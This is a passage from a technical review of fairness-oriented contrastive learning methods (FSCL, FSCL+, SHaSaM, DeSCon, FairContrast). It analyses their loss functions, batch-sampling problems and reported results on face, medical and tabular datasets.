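| Same-sex negatives only (FSCL) | −0.78 | −0.54 |

Removing only the positives makes the problem much worse, because encoding sex then halves the loss. Restricting the negatives to the anchor's own sex is enough to make encoding sex increase the loss, whether or not the positives are removed.

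The penalty has a simple form. If encoding sex adds $\delta$ to the cosine of every same-sex pair and subtracts $\delta$ from every mixed pair, the mean loss rises by exactly

$$2q\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

where $q$ is the average share of an anchor's positives that have the other sex. Here $q$ is 0.2, which gives $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.3/0.5 = 0.24$. For attractiveness and sex in CelebA's training set, $q$ is about 0.41. Unlike the advantage that SupCon gives to encoding sex, this penalty does not shrink as the encoder gets better at separating the labels.

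The restriction also changes which samples training pushes away from the anchor. With a blind encoder and a woman with $y=1$ as the anchor, the one woman with $y=0$ makes up 2.9% of SupCon's denominator and receives 2.9% of the push. Under FSCL, she is the only negative and receives all of it. Training therefore pushes rare data groups away from the wrong label much more strongly, even before any reweighting.

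With two target labels, FSCL and SupCon have the same minimum, where all samples with the same label share one point and the two points are opposite each other. The two losses reward different representations before training reaches that minimum, which matters because real training may stop early.

This minimum of FSCL's loss corresponds to equalized odds and not to demographic parity, because the vectors are independent of the sensitive group only within each label. In CelebA's training set, 68% of women and 28% of men have the label attractive, so vectors that contain only the label still reveal something about sex. Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, interpret FSCL's repulsion as spreading out the vectors within each sensitive group. They prove that vectors are independent of the group if they follow the same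 distribution in every group, which FSCL does not require.

### Equal weight for each data group

FSCL still weights every anchor equally and averages over all of an anchor's positives together, so large data groups dominate. FSCL+ corrects this with two more averages, which Park and colleagues call group-wise normalization.

To derive it, sort the anchors by data group and each anchor's positives by sensitive group. Let $D_{jk}$ be the anchors with target label $j$ and sensitive attribute $k$, and let $P_m(i)$ be the positives of anchor $i$ that belong to sensitive group $m$. Under FSCL, the total weight of $D_{jk}$ is its number of members, and the weight of $P_m(i)$ is its share of the positives. Dividing by the size of each set makes these weights equal:

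$$L_{\text{FSCL+}} = -\sum_{j,k} \frac{1}{|D_{jk}|} \sum_{i \in D_{jk}} \sum_{m} \frac{1}{|P_m(i)|} \sum_{p \in P_m(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{n \in T(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_n/\tau)}$$

In the batch of 20, a woman with $y=1$ has eight female positives and one male positive. FSCL gives each positive one ninth of the weight, while FSCL+ gives the man half and splits the other half among the women, so each woman gets one sixteenth. For this anchor, encoding sex raises the loss by 0.6 under FSCL+ instead of 0.13. FSCL+ also raises the weight of the man with $y=1$ as an anchor from a twentieth of the total to a quarter.

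The weights change less in CelebA, where the groups are less lopsided, but the changes are still large.

| Share of the weight in CelebA | FSCL | FSCL+ |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive women, among all anchors | 40% | 25% |
| Attractive men, among all anchors | 12% | 25% |
| Pairs of women, among attractive positive pairs | 60% | 25% |
| Mixed pairs, among attractive positive pairs | 35% | 50% |
| Pairs of men, among attractive positive pairs | 5% | 25% |

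Over the training set, the average weight of cross-sex positives rises only from 41% to 50%, so the direct penalty for encoding sex grows by about a fifth. Most of the effect of FSCL+ on this dataset probably comes from the balance between groups.

As written, the FSCL+ loss also has a smaller scale than the FSCL loss. A batch of 128 images has 256 views, so the weights in FSCL add up to 256. With two labels and two sexes, the weights in FSCL+ add up to only 8. If the code follows the sums literally, the gradient is about 32 times smaller, and a learning rate that suits FSCL may be far too low for FSCL+.

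To test whether the normalization evens out the groups, Park and colleagues divided CelebA's test set into eight groups by attractiveness, sex and age. They measured compactness as the average similarity of vectors within a group, and separability as the average similarity to vectors with the opposite label. They then scaled each set of eight values to add up to 1, so the average is 0.125. The standard deviation of compactness fell from 0.084 with FSCL to 0.038 with FSCL+, or from about two thirds of the average to less than a third. The standard deviation of separability fell from 0.031 to 0.024. Because the scaling removes the absolute values, we can't tell from these figures whether the loose groups became tighter or the tight groups looser.

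### Batches with too few valid pairs

Every anchor has at least one positive, because each image supplies two views, but it may have no negatives. If a batch has no sample with the anchor's sex and a different label, the denominator is an empty sum and the loss is infinite. FSCL+ also divides by zero when one of the sensitive groups is missing from an anchor's positives. The formulas don't cover either case, so an implementation has to skip the anchor or the missing group.

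This hardly ever happens with attractiveness and sex. The rarest data group in CelebA, attractive men, supplies about 15 of the 128 images in an average batch. But when the sensitive attribute combines sex and age, an anchor's negatives must match it in both. Park and colleagues report that only 1,719 of the 162,770 training photographs show older men labelled attractive, which is about 1.4 per batch. With random sampling, about 26% of batches contain none of them and about 35% contain exactly one.

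If a batch contains no images of older men labelled attractive, the roughly 18 images of older men not labelled attractive have no negatives. If it contains exactly one, those 18 images are pushed away only from that image's two views. FSCL+ also gives these two views, as anchors, the same total weight as the roughly 96 views of young women labelled attractive, or 48 times as much per view. The gradient then depends heavily on which photograph the batch contains.

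Nicollier and colleagues faced a similar problem with their loss, which compares each sensitive group's distribution with a fixed target. They leave out any group with only one sample in the batch. To compensate, they add a term computed on the whole batch, including those samples, and found that it stabilised training. FSCL has no such term.

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images reduces the chance of drawing no older attractive man from 26% to about 0.4%. If memory is too limited for larger batches, a queue of vectors from earlier batches can supply extra negatives, as in other contrastive methods. A third option is to draw a fixed number of images from each data group. With equal numbers, FSCL and FSCL+ weight the pairs almost identically, so the normalization becomes nearly redundant. But if each batch had 16 images from each of eight groups, an epoch would include every older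 attractive man about 12 times and omit most young attractive women, and the encoder might memorise the rare photographs.

No sampling scheme helps when the correlation is perfect. If all women have $y=1$ and all men have $y=0$, no anchor has a valid negative or a cross-sex positive. Park and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of their dog and cat data, where every cat was black and every dog was white. They judged the task almost unsolvable from image-level labels, so they mixed the colours at 5 to 1 instead.

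### How Park and colleagues tested the losses

All methods use a ResNet-18 encoder, and every result is an average over three runs. For the contrastive losses, Park and colleagues train the encoder for 100 epochs at a temperature of 0.1, chosen from the analysis of SupCon. They then train a classifier with one hidden layer for 10 epochs.

On CelebA, the target attributes are those that correlate most strongly with sex or age, except for the most extreme cases, such as heavy make-up, which appears on only 22 men in the test set. The benchmark therefore excludes the correlations for which valid negatives would be hardest to find. On UTK Face, the target is sex, and the sensitive attribute is either age (above or below 35) or ethnicity (Caucasian or not). The training set has 10,000 faces, and the validation and test sets have 2,400 each. For dogs and cats, the target is species, and fur colour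 is treated as the sensitive attribute. The test sets for UTK Face and for dogs and cats contain equal numbers of images from every data group.

Unlike most competing methods, FSCL has no setting that trades fairness against accuracy. This makes it easier to use than adversarial training, but the user can't choose the balance. For the adversarial methods, Park and colleagues tried weights between 0.01 and 0.1 on the reversed gradient, and a wider search might have found fairer models.

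### Results on CelebA

The table gives the EO gap followed by the accuracy. MFD, in the last column, is the strongest competing method in most pairings. It uses distillation to train a student network whose features for each sensitive group match a teacher network's average features over all the groups.

| Target | Sensitive attribute | SupCon | FSCL | FSCL+ | MFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Sex | 30.5 / 80.5 | 11.5 / 79.1 | 6.5 / 79.1 | 7.4 / 78.0 |
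| Attractive | Age | 21.7 / 80.1 | 13.0 / 79.1 | 12.4 / 79.1 | 14.9 / 80.0 |
| Big nose | Sex | 20.7 / 84.6 | 7.0 / 82.1 | 4.7 / 82.9 | 7.3 / 78.0 |
| Big nose | Age | 16.9 / 84.4 | 6.4 / 83.8 | 4.8 / 84.1 | 5.4 / 78.0 |
| Bags under eyes | Sex | 20.8 / 84.3 | 3.8 / 82.7 | 3.0 / 83.4 | 8.7 / 79.0 |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 10.8 / 84.0 | 1.8 / 82.0 | 1.6 / 83.5 | 5.2 / 78.0 |
| Attractive and open mouth | Sex | 22.8 / 74.0 | 8.1 / 74.1 | 3.6 / 74.8 | 8.7 / 74.0 |
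| Big nose and bags under eyes | Sex | 12.5 / 72.7 | 6.8 / 71.1 | 2.5 / 70.8 | 9.0 / 70.0 |
| Attractive | Sex and age | 24.4 / 81.7 | 19.9 / 79.4 | 17.0 / 77.2 | 19.4 / 76.1 |
| Average | | 20.1 / 80.7 | 8.7 / 79.3 | 6.2 / 79.4 | 9.6 / 76.8 |

Changing the negatives accounts for most of the improvement. On average, it cuts the gap by 11.4 points and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. The normalization cuts the gap by another 2.5 points without lowering accuracy, although in the pairings with age its benefit is sometimes no larger than the variation between runs. For attractiveness and age, for example, the gap is 13.0 ± 0.6 without the normalization and 12.4 ± 0.5 with it.

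The two rows with combined targets show smaller gaps partly because of how the gap is averaged. Each combines two attributes into four labels, and Park and colleagues average the gap over every predicted label as well as every true one. Suppose a classifier recognises some label 20 percentage points more often for women than for men. With two labels, men receive the wrong label 20 points more often, so both gaps are 20 and so is their average. With four labels, the 20 points of extra errors for men may be spread over three wrong labels. The four gaps then add up to 40, and their average is 10. A gap of 3.6 in these rows is therefore comparable to about 7 in the others.

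The worst result is for sex and age combined, where FSCL+ leaves a gap of 17.0 points and accuracy falls from 81.7% to 77.2%. The normalization accounts for 2.2 of the 4.5 points lost. Many batches lack valid negatives in this case, but batch composition may not be the only cause of the large gap, because age alone already leaves a gap of 12.4 points for the same target. With four sensitive groups, the gap is an average over six pairs, so the worst pair may differ by more than 17 points.

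### Adversaries, generated faces and group DRO

Park and colleagues made the most comparisons on the pairing of attractiveness and sex. Among the methods below, LNL combines an adversary with a penalty on mutual information. FD-VAE splits the vector into parts and discards the part that holds the sensitive attribute. Group DRO trains an ordinary classifier but concentrates on whichever data group currently has the highest loss.

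| Method | EO gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.8 | 79.6 |
| Cross-entropy with generated faces | 24.1 | 79.6 |
| Cross-entropy with GRL | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| LNL | 21.8 | 79.9 |
| FD-VAE | 15.1 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, standard | 21.3 | 76.3 |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation and group adjustments | 8.0 | 77.1 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 4.0 | 74.7 |
| SupCon with GRL | 21.0 | 76.6 |
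| FSCL+ | 6.5 | 79.1 |
| FSCL+ with GRL | 9.0 | 79.2 |
| FSCL+ with generated faces | 4.2 | 79.6 |

An alternative to changing the pairs is to keep SupCon and train the encoder against an adversary, as GRL does. This lowers SupCon's gap from 30.5 to 21.0 but also lowers accuracy by 3.9 points. FSCL+ lowers the gap to 6.5 and loses only 1.4 points of accuracy. Adding GRL to FSCL+ raises the gap to 9.0, possibly because an adversary given only the vectors pushes the encoder towards demographic parity, while FSCL+ pushes it towards equal treatment within each label. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation.

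Park and colleagues found that early-stopped group DRO has the smallest gap in the table, but its accuracy is 4.4 points lower than that of FSCL+. Neither method is better on both measures, so the choice depends on whether a gap of 2.5 points is worth the lower accuracy. A small gap alone proves little, since a classifier that gives everyone the same label has a gap of zero. Group DRO is also sensitive to its settings. Its gap is 21.3 without early stopping or strong regularisation, and its results with strong regularisation still vary by 2 points or more between runs.

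Adding generated faces to the training set improves both the fairness and the accuracy of FSCL+. The faces come from an earlier method by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which uses a generative network to create faces in which attractiveness and sex are uncorrelated. With them, FSCL+ has a gap of 4.2 and an accuracy of 79.6%, the same accuracy as plain cross-entropy. Its gap is nearly as small as that of early-stopped group DRO, and its accuracy is 4.9 points higher. Balancing the data this way does not replace changing the loss, because the extra faces only narrow the gap for cross-entropy from 27.8 to 24.1, while FSCL+ reaches 6.5 without them.

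### Balanced test sets

Fairness and accuracy conflict less on the balanced test sets. For dogs and cats, FSCL, FSCL+ and MFD all have higher accuracy than the losses they build on. A classifier that uses black fur as a hint for "cat" gains accuracy when most black animals in the test set are cats, but loses accuracy when half of them are dogs, as in the balanced set. CelebA's test photographs presumably have much the same correlation between sex and the target as its training photographs, so part of the accuracy that FSCL loses there came from using sex as a hint. An auditor can check whether an encoder has become worse at recognising the target by comparing accuracy on equal numbers from each data group.

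On UTK Face, FSCL+ has the smallest gap at all three levels of imbalance, and its lead grows as the imbalance rises from 2:1 to 4:1. Its accuracy is close to SupCon's when the sensitive attribute is ethnicity, and it is the most accurate method when the sensitive attribute is age. In the age experiments, FD-VAE has about the same gap as FSCL but is clearly less accurate.

### Reruns by other researchers

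FSCL is still a standard baseline for new methods, for example in *SHaSaM* (2026). Two independent comparisons are better evidence of how far its original results carry over.

*FairViT* (2024) reran FSCL and FSCL+ on CelebA using the published code. It measures equal opportunity, so its gaps cover only people with the positive label. With attractiveness as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute, the gap was 14.4 points for an ordinary vision transformer, 1.8 for FSCL and 0.8 for FSCL+. The improvement therefore holds, but this time the normalization lowered accuracy, from 79.1% with FSCL to 77.3% with FSCL+. Women and men still received positive predictions at very different rates, with a difference of 26 points for FSCL+ and 32 for the ordinary transformer. A loss that aims at equalized odds should leave such a difference when the base rates differ this much.

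FairViT's own method, a transformer with learned attention masks, reached 84.0% accuracy with a gap of 1.2 points. It trained in about 5 minutes, compared with about 35 for FSCL+. FairViT attributes FSCL+'s slowness to computation that grows with the cube of the input size. However, the number of operations in the loss needs to grow only with the square of the batch size, because all of an anchor's positives share one denominator. The published code or the two-stage training may explain the rest of the difference in training time.

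*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared FSCL+ with ordinary training on faces and on medical images, again with a ResNet-18 and three runs. Its gap is the difference in performance between the best and worst sensitive groups. Performance is accuracy for faces and AUC (AUROC in per cent) for medical images. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training, then for FSCL+.

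| Task | Sensitive attribute | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair | Sex | 81.3 → 81.7 | 6.3 → 5.7 |
| CelebA, smiling | Sex | 91.9 → 91.8 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| UTK Face | Sex | 78.1 → 80.0 | 3.3 → 2.9 |
| UTK Face | Race | 81.7 → 83.6 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 84.1 → 82.2 | 2.8 → 0.8 |
| Skin lesions | Age | 84.1 → 81.2 | 13.1 → 15.8 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 82.3 → 82.7 | 1.5 → 1.9 |
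| Chest X-rays | Race | 82.3 → 82.7 | 0.4 → 0.5 |
| Glaucoma | Sex | 81.6 → 80.0 | 2.4 → 1.1 |
| Glaucoma | Race | 82.6 → 79.3 | 6.6 → 7.6 |

On faces, FSCL+ narrows every gap and usually raises accuracy, although the gains are much smaller than the falls in EO gap on CelebA. This is partly due to the measure, since two groups can have the same accuracy but very different kinds of error. On skin and glaucoma images, FSCL+ lowers the AUC in all four comparisons and widens the gap in the two that started with the largest gaps. For skin lesions and age, the AUC of the worst-served group falls from 75.1 to 70.7.

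The gap between the sexes on skin lesions narrowed because the AUC fell by about 3 points for the better-served sex and by only 1 point for the other. Tan and colleagues therefore count the result as harm to both.

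## Selecting hard pairs and adapting them to faces, tables and speech

FSCL uses whatever valid pairs a random batch contains. Rare data groups supply few of these pairs, and many of the others are too easy to improve the encoder much. Later methods deliberately select the samples. Some also adapt the approach to face recognition, tables and speech, where the pairs that make FSCL fair may not exist.

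### Equal numbers of hard pairs

*SHaSaM* (Submodular Hard Sample Mining) fills each batch with 16 anchor images, 16 positives and 16 negatives. The anchors all belong to one data group, such as women labelled attractive. The positives have the same target label as the anchors but a different sex, and the negatives have the same sex but a different target label. These two sets are FSCL's SG and TG sets. *SHaSaM* looks for hard positives, which are far from the anchors, and hard negatives, which are close to them.

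*SHaSaM* scores whole sets of images, because taking the 16 hardest one by one could produce 16 near-copies. It uses submodular functions, which have diminishing returns, so an image adds less to a set that already contains similar images. One such function, facility location, adds up the similarity of every image to the chosen image most like it. Suppose four photographs form two near-identical pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within a pair, 0.1 between pairs, and 1 between a photograph and itself. Choosing one photograph gives a score of 2.1. Adding its near-copy raises the score by 0.1, while adding a photograph from the other pair raises it by 1.7.

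Comparing every possible set of 16 would take far too long, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding the image that raises the score most. For facility location, this always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. Training then runs as follows:

1. At the start of each epoch, draw a random fifth of the training set, leaving out the images from the previous epoch.
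2. For each batch, pick a target label and a value of the sensitive attribute at random.
3. From that data group, choose 16 anchors that differ as much as possible from one another.
4. Choose the 16 positives that add most to what the anchors already cover.
5. Choose the 16 negatives that have most in common with the anchors.
6. Make two views of each image, 96 in total, then compute the loss and update the encoder.

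Every anchor now has negatives and cross-sex positives, and rare data groups serve as anchors as often as common ones. The sampling therefore has much of the same effect as the weights in FSCL+.

The version of the loss that performed best is

$$L = \frac{1}{3|A|} \sum_{v} \max\Big(\min\big(\max_{a \in A} S_{va},\; \max_{n \in N} S_{vn}\big) - \max_{p \in P} S_{vp},\; 0\Big)$$

where $v$ runs over the batch, $A$, $P$ and $N$ are the anchors, positives and negatives, and $S$ is the cosine similarity. The formula becomes simpler once we ask which set $v$ belongs to. An anchor has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its term is its similarity to the nearest negative minus its similarity to the nearest positive. By the same reasoning, a negative's term is its similarity to the nearest anchor minus its similarity to the nearest positive. A positive's term is always zero.

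The loss is therefore zero when two conditions hold. Each attractive woman must be at least as close to some attractive man as to any woman not labelled attractive, and each woman not labelled attractive must be no closer to the attractive women than to the attractive men. Even a slight encoding of sex breaks the second condition. The blind encoder from the batch of 20 gives pairs with the same label a similarity of 0.5 and all other pairs 0. If it also adds 0.1 for same-sex pairs and subtracts 0.1 for mixed pairs, each negative has a similarity of 0.1 to the anchors and −0.1 to the positives, and contributes 0.2 to the sum.

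The loss is also zero if the encoder gives every image the same vector, so a low loss doesn't prove that the encoder separates the labels. The accuracies on CelebA show that training did not produce such an encoder. Each cell gives the EO gap followed by the accuracy for a ResNet-18 encoder.

| Target | Sensitive attribute | FSCL+ | SHaSaM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Sex | 6.5 / 79.1 | 5.5 / 81.3 |
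| Attractive | Age | 12.4 / 79.1 | 9.9 / 79.6 |
| Big nose | Sex | 4.7 / 82.9 | 3.3 / 84.7 |
| Big nose | Age | 4.8 / 84.1 | 3.9 / 87.0 |
| Bags under eyes | Sex | 3.0 / 83.4 | 2.6 / 85.8 |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 1.6 / 83.5 | 1.6 / 84.4 |
| Big nose and bags under eyes | Sex | 2.5 / 70.8 | 2.2 / 71.8 |
| Attractive | Sex and age | 17.0 / 77.2 | 14.6 / 79.5 |
| Average | | 6.6 / 80.0 | 5.5 / 81.8 |

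Accuracy improves more consistently than fairness. Accuracy rises in all eight pairings. The gap falls by at most 2.5 points (the abstract gives 2.7), and the change is no larger than the variation between runs in three pairings, the two with bags under the eyes alone and the one with the combined target. *SHaSaM* marks the FSCL+ results as a re-implementation, but all sixteen figures match those published by Park and colleagues to the decimal, so the table probably compares new runs with old ones.

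On UTK Face, with sex as the target and ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, *SHaSaM* had a smaller gap and higher accuracy than FSCL+ at imbalances of 2, 3 and 4 to 1. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers.

*SHaSaM* has the smallest average gap over the eight CelebA pairings when the encoder is a vision transformer, at 5.4 points, compared with 6.1 for FSCL and 6.8 for FairViT, the transformer with learned attention masks. Accuracy is roughly 84% for both *SHaSaM* and FairViT and 82.7% for FSCL. In one of the comparisons that use equal opportunity, FSCL+ has a smaller gap than *SHaSaM*, 1.8 points against 2.1, but is 2.7 points less accurate. That comparison uses attractiveness as the target and brown hair as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute.

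### The loss matters more than the mining

An ablation separates the choice of images from the loss. All six versions have attractiveness as the target.

| Loss | Images | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | Random | 30.5 / 80.5 | 21.7 / 80.1 |
| SupCon | Mined | 24.6 / 81.5 | 14.3 / 81.0 |
| FSCL+ | Random | 6.5 / 79.1 | 12.4 / 79.1 |
| FSCL+ | Mined | 5.9 / 79.0 | 9.9 / 79.3 |
| SHaSaM | Random | 5.7 / 80.3 | 9.0 / 79.4 |
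| SHaSaM | Mined | 5.6 / 81.3 | 9.9 / 79.6 |

Hard, balanced batches are not enough to make SupCon fair. The standard loss uses every image as an anchor, including the attractive men whom the algorithm picked as positives. All the negatives for these men are women, so encoding sex still helps the model separate the men from their negatives.

Mining helps FSCL+ with age, where the gap falls from 12.4 to 9.9. But with the new loss, random images are about as fair as mined ones. Mining adds a point of accuracy for sex, and the gap for age is 0.9 points wider with mining, which is close to the variation between runs. A practitioner could reasonably begin with random images in the three sets and add mining only if it improves results on validation data.

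Larger sets reduce the gap for sex, but only slightly beyond 16 images. The gap is 7.0 with 8 images per set (worse than FSCL+), 5.6 with 16, and 5.5 with 24.

Hard mining also risks favoring mislabeled photographs, an effect these experiments do not measure. The algorithm selects photographs that lie far from others with the same label and close to those with the opposite label, as mislabeled photographs do. Attractiveness is a matter of opinion, so CelebA probably contains many wrong labels for it.

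### Choosing pairs without group labels

All these rules require labels for each person's sex or age. In *Reducing Representation Bias through Fairness-Driven Sampling in Contrastive Learning*, Maritn and Ogbuokiri (2026) address self-supervised training without such labels. Their algorithm infers subgroups from the similarities between vectors and uses them to choose positives and negatives, so that rare subgroups appear in more pairs. They report better representation of these subgroups and accuracy competitive with ordinary sampling.

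The inferred subgroups need not be demographic groups. An encoder may cluster photographs by background or lighting, and balancing those clusters would do little for women or older people. Clusters that follow sex at first will stop doing so once the encoder no longer encodes sex. Anyone using the method should therefore check the clusters against group labels for a small sample. If everyone is labelled, the known groups can be balanced directly. *FairSimCLR*, a version of SimCLR for photographs of skin disease, does this in its sampling and adds a penalty for disparities between the groups' vectors.

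### Face recognition has no cross-group positives

A face recognition system decides that two photographs show the same person if the similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold. During training, the target label is the person's identity.

This removes the part of FSCL that discourages encoding the sensitive attribute. Each person in the training data belongs to one ethnic group, so all the anchor's positives come from the anchor's own group. The share $q$ of positives from other groups is then zero, which makes FSCL's penalty from the earlier formula, $2q\delta/\tau$, zero as well. If the negatives also come from the anchor's group, encoding ethnicity raises the similarity of positives and negatives equally and leaves the loss unchanged. Such a loss can still help by separating people who resemble one another within each group.

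Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, build on this with a loss called DeSCon. They add a SupCon term to ArcFace, a standard loss that gives each identity a centre vector and pulls that person's photographs towards it. ArcFace compares each photograph with the centres of people from all groups, so DeSCon as a whole still has some reason to encode ethnicity. The SupCon term takes its negatives by one of three rules:

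- DeSCon-All uses photographs of everyone else in the batch.
- DeSCon-WG uses only people from the anchor's own group.
- DeSCon-Hard uses the 10 photographs from that group that are most similar to the anchor.

When the training data are unbalanced, each photograph's loss has the weight

$$w_d = \frac{N}{D N_d}$$

where $N$ is the number of training photographs, $D$ the number of groups and $N_d$ the number of photographs from group $d$. With four groups, a group that supplies 10% of the photographs gets a weight of 2.5, and one that supplies 70% gets 0.36. In a balanced dataset every weight is 1.

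### Measuring unequal false matches

A false match is a pair of different people whom the system accepts as the same person. Linghu and colleagues apply one threshold to everybody, as an international standard for biometric testing (ISO/IEC 19795-10) recommends, and compute the false match rate $r_i$ of each group. They then summarise the inequality with a Gini coefficient:

$$\text{FPD} = \frac{D}{D-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |r_i - r_j|}{2D^2\,\bar r}$$

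where $\bar r$ is the average of the groups' rates. FPD, the false positive differential, is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when all the false matches fall on one group. It is a relative measure, so it does not reveal how common false matches are. The same formula applied to wrongly rejected pairs gives FND, the false negative differential.

Older papers instead choose the best threshold for each group and report the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies, although a deployed system usually has only one threshold. The two approaches can rank models differently. On Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a test set with four ethnic groups, replacing ArcFace's IResNet50 encoder with the deeper IResNet100 lowers the standard deviation from 0.93 to 0.67 but raises FPD from 0.637 to 0.879.

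### DeSCon's results and its rivals

The models in the next table were trained on BUPT-BalancedFace, which contains over 1.3 million photographs of more than 28,000 people, balanced across four ethnic groups. Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) is balanced by ethnicity and sex, while the VGGFace2 test set is unbalanced. RamFace and MixFairFace are earlier methods that also change the training. The values in the table are FPD, and 50 and 100 refer to the two encoders.

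| Method | RFW, 50 | RFW, 100 | BFW, 50 | BFW, 100 | VGGFace2, 50 | VGGFace2, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.637 | 0.879 | 0.440 | 0.641 | 0.789 | 0.865 |
| RamFace | 0.819 | 0.940 | 0.662 | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| MixFairFace | 0.758 | 0.577 | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| DeSCon-All | 0.697 | 0.758 | 0.546 | 0.377 | 0.807 | 0.801 |
| DeSCon-WG | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.545 | 0.546 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
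| DeSCon-Hard | 0.577 | 0.637 | 0.418 | 0.344 | 0.767 | 0.798 |

Linghu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the threshold. Systems operate at very low false match rates, so only the few most similar pairs of strangers matter. DeSCon-Hard acts on those pairs within each group, while DeSCon-WG acts on more negatives and lacks the same control over the most similar pairs.

The RFW figures are too coarse to support this. Every FPD value the paper reports on RFW lies within 0.001 of an odd multiple of 1/33. With four groups of equal size, the formula gives exactly this pattern if each model makes 11 false matches in total. If those matches are divided among the groups as 0, 1, 4 and 6, FPD is 0.636, nearly the same as ArcFace's value with the smaller encoder. Moving one match to get 0, 2, 3 and 6 changes FPD to 0.576, the value of DeSCon-Hard. Moving two more to get 0, 0, 3 and 8 changes it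 to 0.818, the value of DeSCon-WG.

The loss itself is another reason to doubt that keeping only the 10 hardest negatives makes much difference. DeSCon multiplies the cosines by 64, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.016. If a negative's cosine is 0.1 below that of the nearest negative, the loss pushes it away less than 0.2% as strongly. DeSCon-WG therefore already concentrates on the hardest negatives.

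Still, DeSCon-Hard has a lower FPD than ArcFace in all six columns, which is better evidence than any single column. It is not strong evidence, because the columns come from only two trained networks per method and the paper reports no variation between runs. The contrastive term probably reduces the inequality somewhat, but the ranking of the three rules is unsettled. The order on RFW changes when AdaFace, a newer loss, replaces ArcFace. FPD then falls from 0.940 to 0.577 with DeSCon-All and DeSCon-WG, and to 0.637 with DeSCon-Hard.

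Other methods beat DeSCon in several comparisons. With IResNet50 on RFW, ScoreNorm, which adjusts the similarity scores of a finished ArcFace model, has practically the same FPD as DeSCon-Hard, but accepts more true matches (75.3% against 74.7%) and has a lower FND (0.108 against 0.119). However, score adjustment requires extra comparisons with other people's photographs, and its demographic versions require knowing or estimating a person's group when the system is in use, while DeSCon requires neither.

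MixFairFace is the strongest competing method on wrongly rejected pairs. With IResNet50 on RFW, it has an FND of 0.086 and the highest true match rate, 77.2%, though its FPD is worse than ArcFace's. With IResNet100, it beats DeSCon-Hard on both kinds of inequality. On IJB-C, a large set of unconstrained photographs, its true match rate with the smaller encoder is 73.4% when the threshold allows only one false match in 100,000, far below ArcFace's 90.9% and DeSCon-Hard's 91.4%.

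Unbalanced training data should favour DeSCon, because the group weights then take effect. BUPT-GlobalFace is one such dataset. After training on it, ArcFace has an FPD of 0.637 on RFW, while DeSCon-Hard has an FPD of 0.455 and the highest true match rate. On BFW, FPD is 0.820 for ArcFace and 0.662 for DeSCon-Hard, but MixFairFace has a lower FPD of 0.640.

### Real rows as positives in tables

SimCLR makes a positive by cropping or recolouring a photograph, which still shows the same thing afterwards. Table rows have no equivalent operation. An earlier contrastive method for fairness adds Gaussian noise to every column, as if the columns were pixel values. *FairContrast* objects that many columns hold categories or whole numbers. There is no value halfway between "married" and "divorced", and noise can change a person's number of children to 1.4. SCARF, a contrastive method designed for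 tables, replaces 60% of a row's values, taking each replacement from another row at random. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be, as when a row describes a retired 19-year-old.

*FairContrast* uses other real people as positives. Suppose the favourable outcome is a high income and men are the privileged group. Each man with a high income gets a randomly chosen woman with a high income as his positive. Everyone else gets a random partner with the same outcome and sex. The supervised version uses people with the other outcome as negatives, while the version that the paper calls unsupervised uses everyone else in the batch. The name "unsupervised" is misleading, because that version also uses outcome labels to choose positives and train a classifier. Both versions train the encoder and classifier together on the sum of a contrastive loss and cross-entropy.

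The paper claims to prove that this pairing suppresses information about sex within each outcome, but its theorem has a sign error. Let $z^+$ be the positive's vector and $\pi$ the share of positives that come from the other sex. The proof first shows, under its assumptions, that

$$I(z; z^+) = I(z; y) + (1-\pi)\, I(z; s \mid y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The contrastive loss rewards a high value on the left, so it also rewards the last term, the information about sex within an outcome. The theorem then puts a minus sign before that term. With the correct sign, pairs of the same sex reward encoding sex, and mixed pairs merely remove the reward. Unlike FSCL, the loss has no penalty in this analysis. And because people without the favourable outcome only ever have partners of their own sex, the reward remains in full for them.

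*FairContrast* nevertheless reports large improvements on three standard datasets. Each cell gives the demographic parity gap in percentage points, taken from the worst of five runs, and then the accuracy.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Plain network | SCARF | FairContrast, unsupervised | FairContrast, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Sex | 18.6 / 84.5 | 18.5 / 82.1 | 12.0 / 84.4 | 2.6 / 84.4 |
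| German Credit | Age | 31.3 / 78.5 | 18.6 / 73.0 | 3.0 / 78.0 | 1.0 / 78.0 |
| Heritage Health | Age | 64.7 / 84.6 | 64.4 / 77.1 | 44.1 / 84.2 | 41.4 / 84.3 |

The supervised version loses at most half a point of accuracy. The choice of positive seems to matter, because a variant that paired each person with a copy of themselves with the sex changed left a gap of 16.4 points on Adult. The German result deserves less weight because that dataset has only 1,000 people, so a gap of 1 point reflects very few decisions. On Heritage Health, which predicts patients' mortality risk, a gap of 41 points remains.

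The paper does not report error rates by group. In Adult, men earn over $50,000 much more often than women, so a gap of only 2.6 points suggests that the classifier treats women and men with the same true income differently. That may be intended if the incomes themselves reflect discrimination. But the paper justifies its pairing by equal opportunity, and its tables cannot show whether the method achieves that.

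### Speech and the reversed loss

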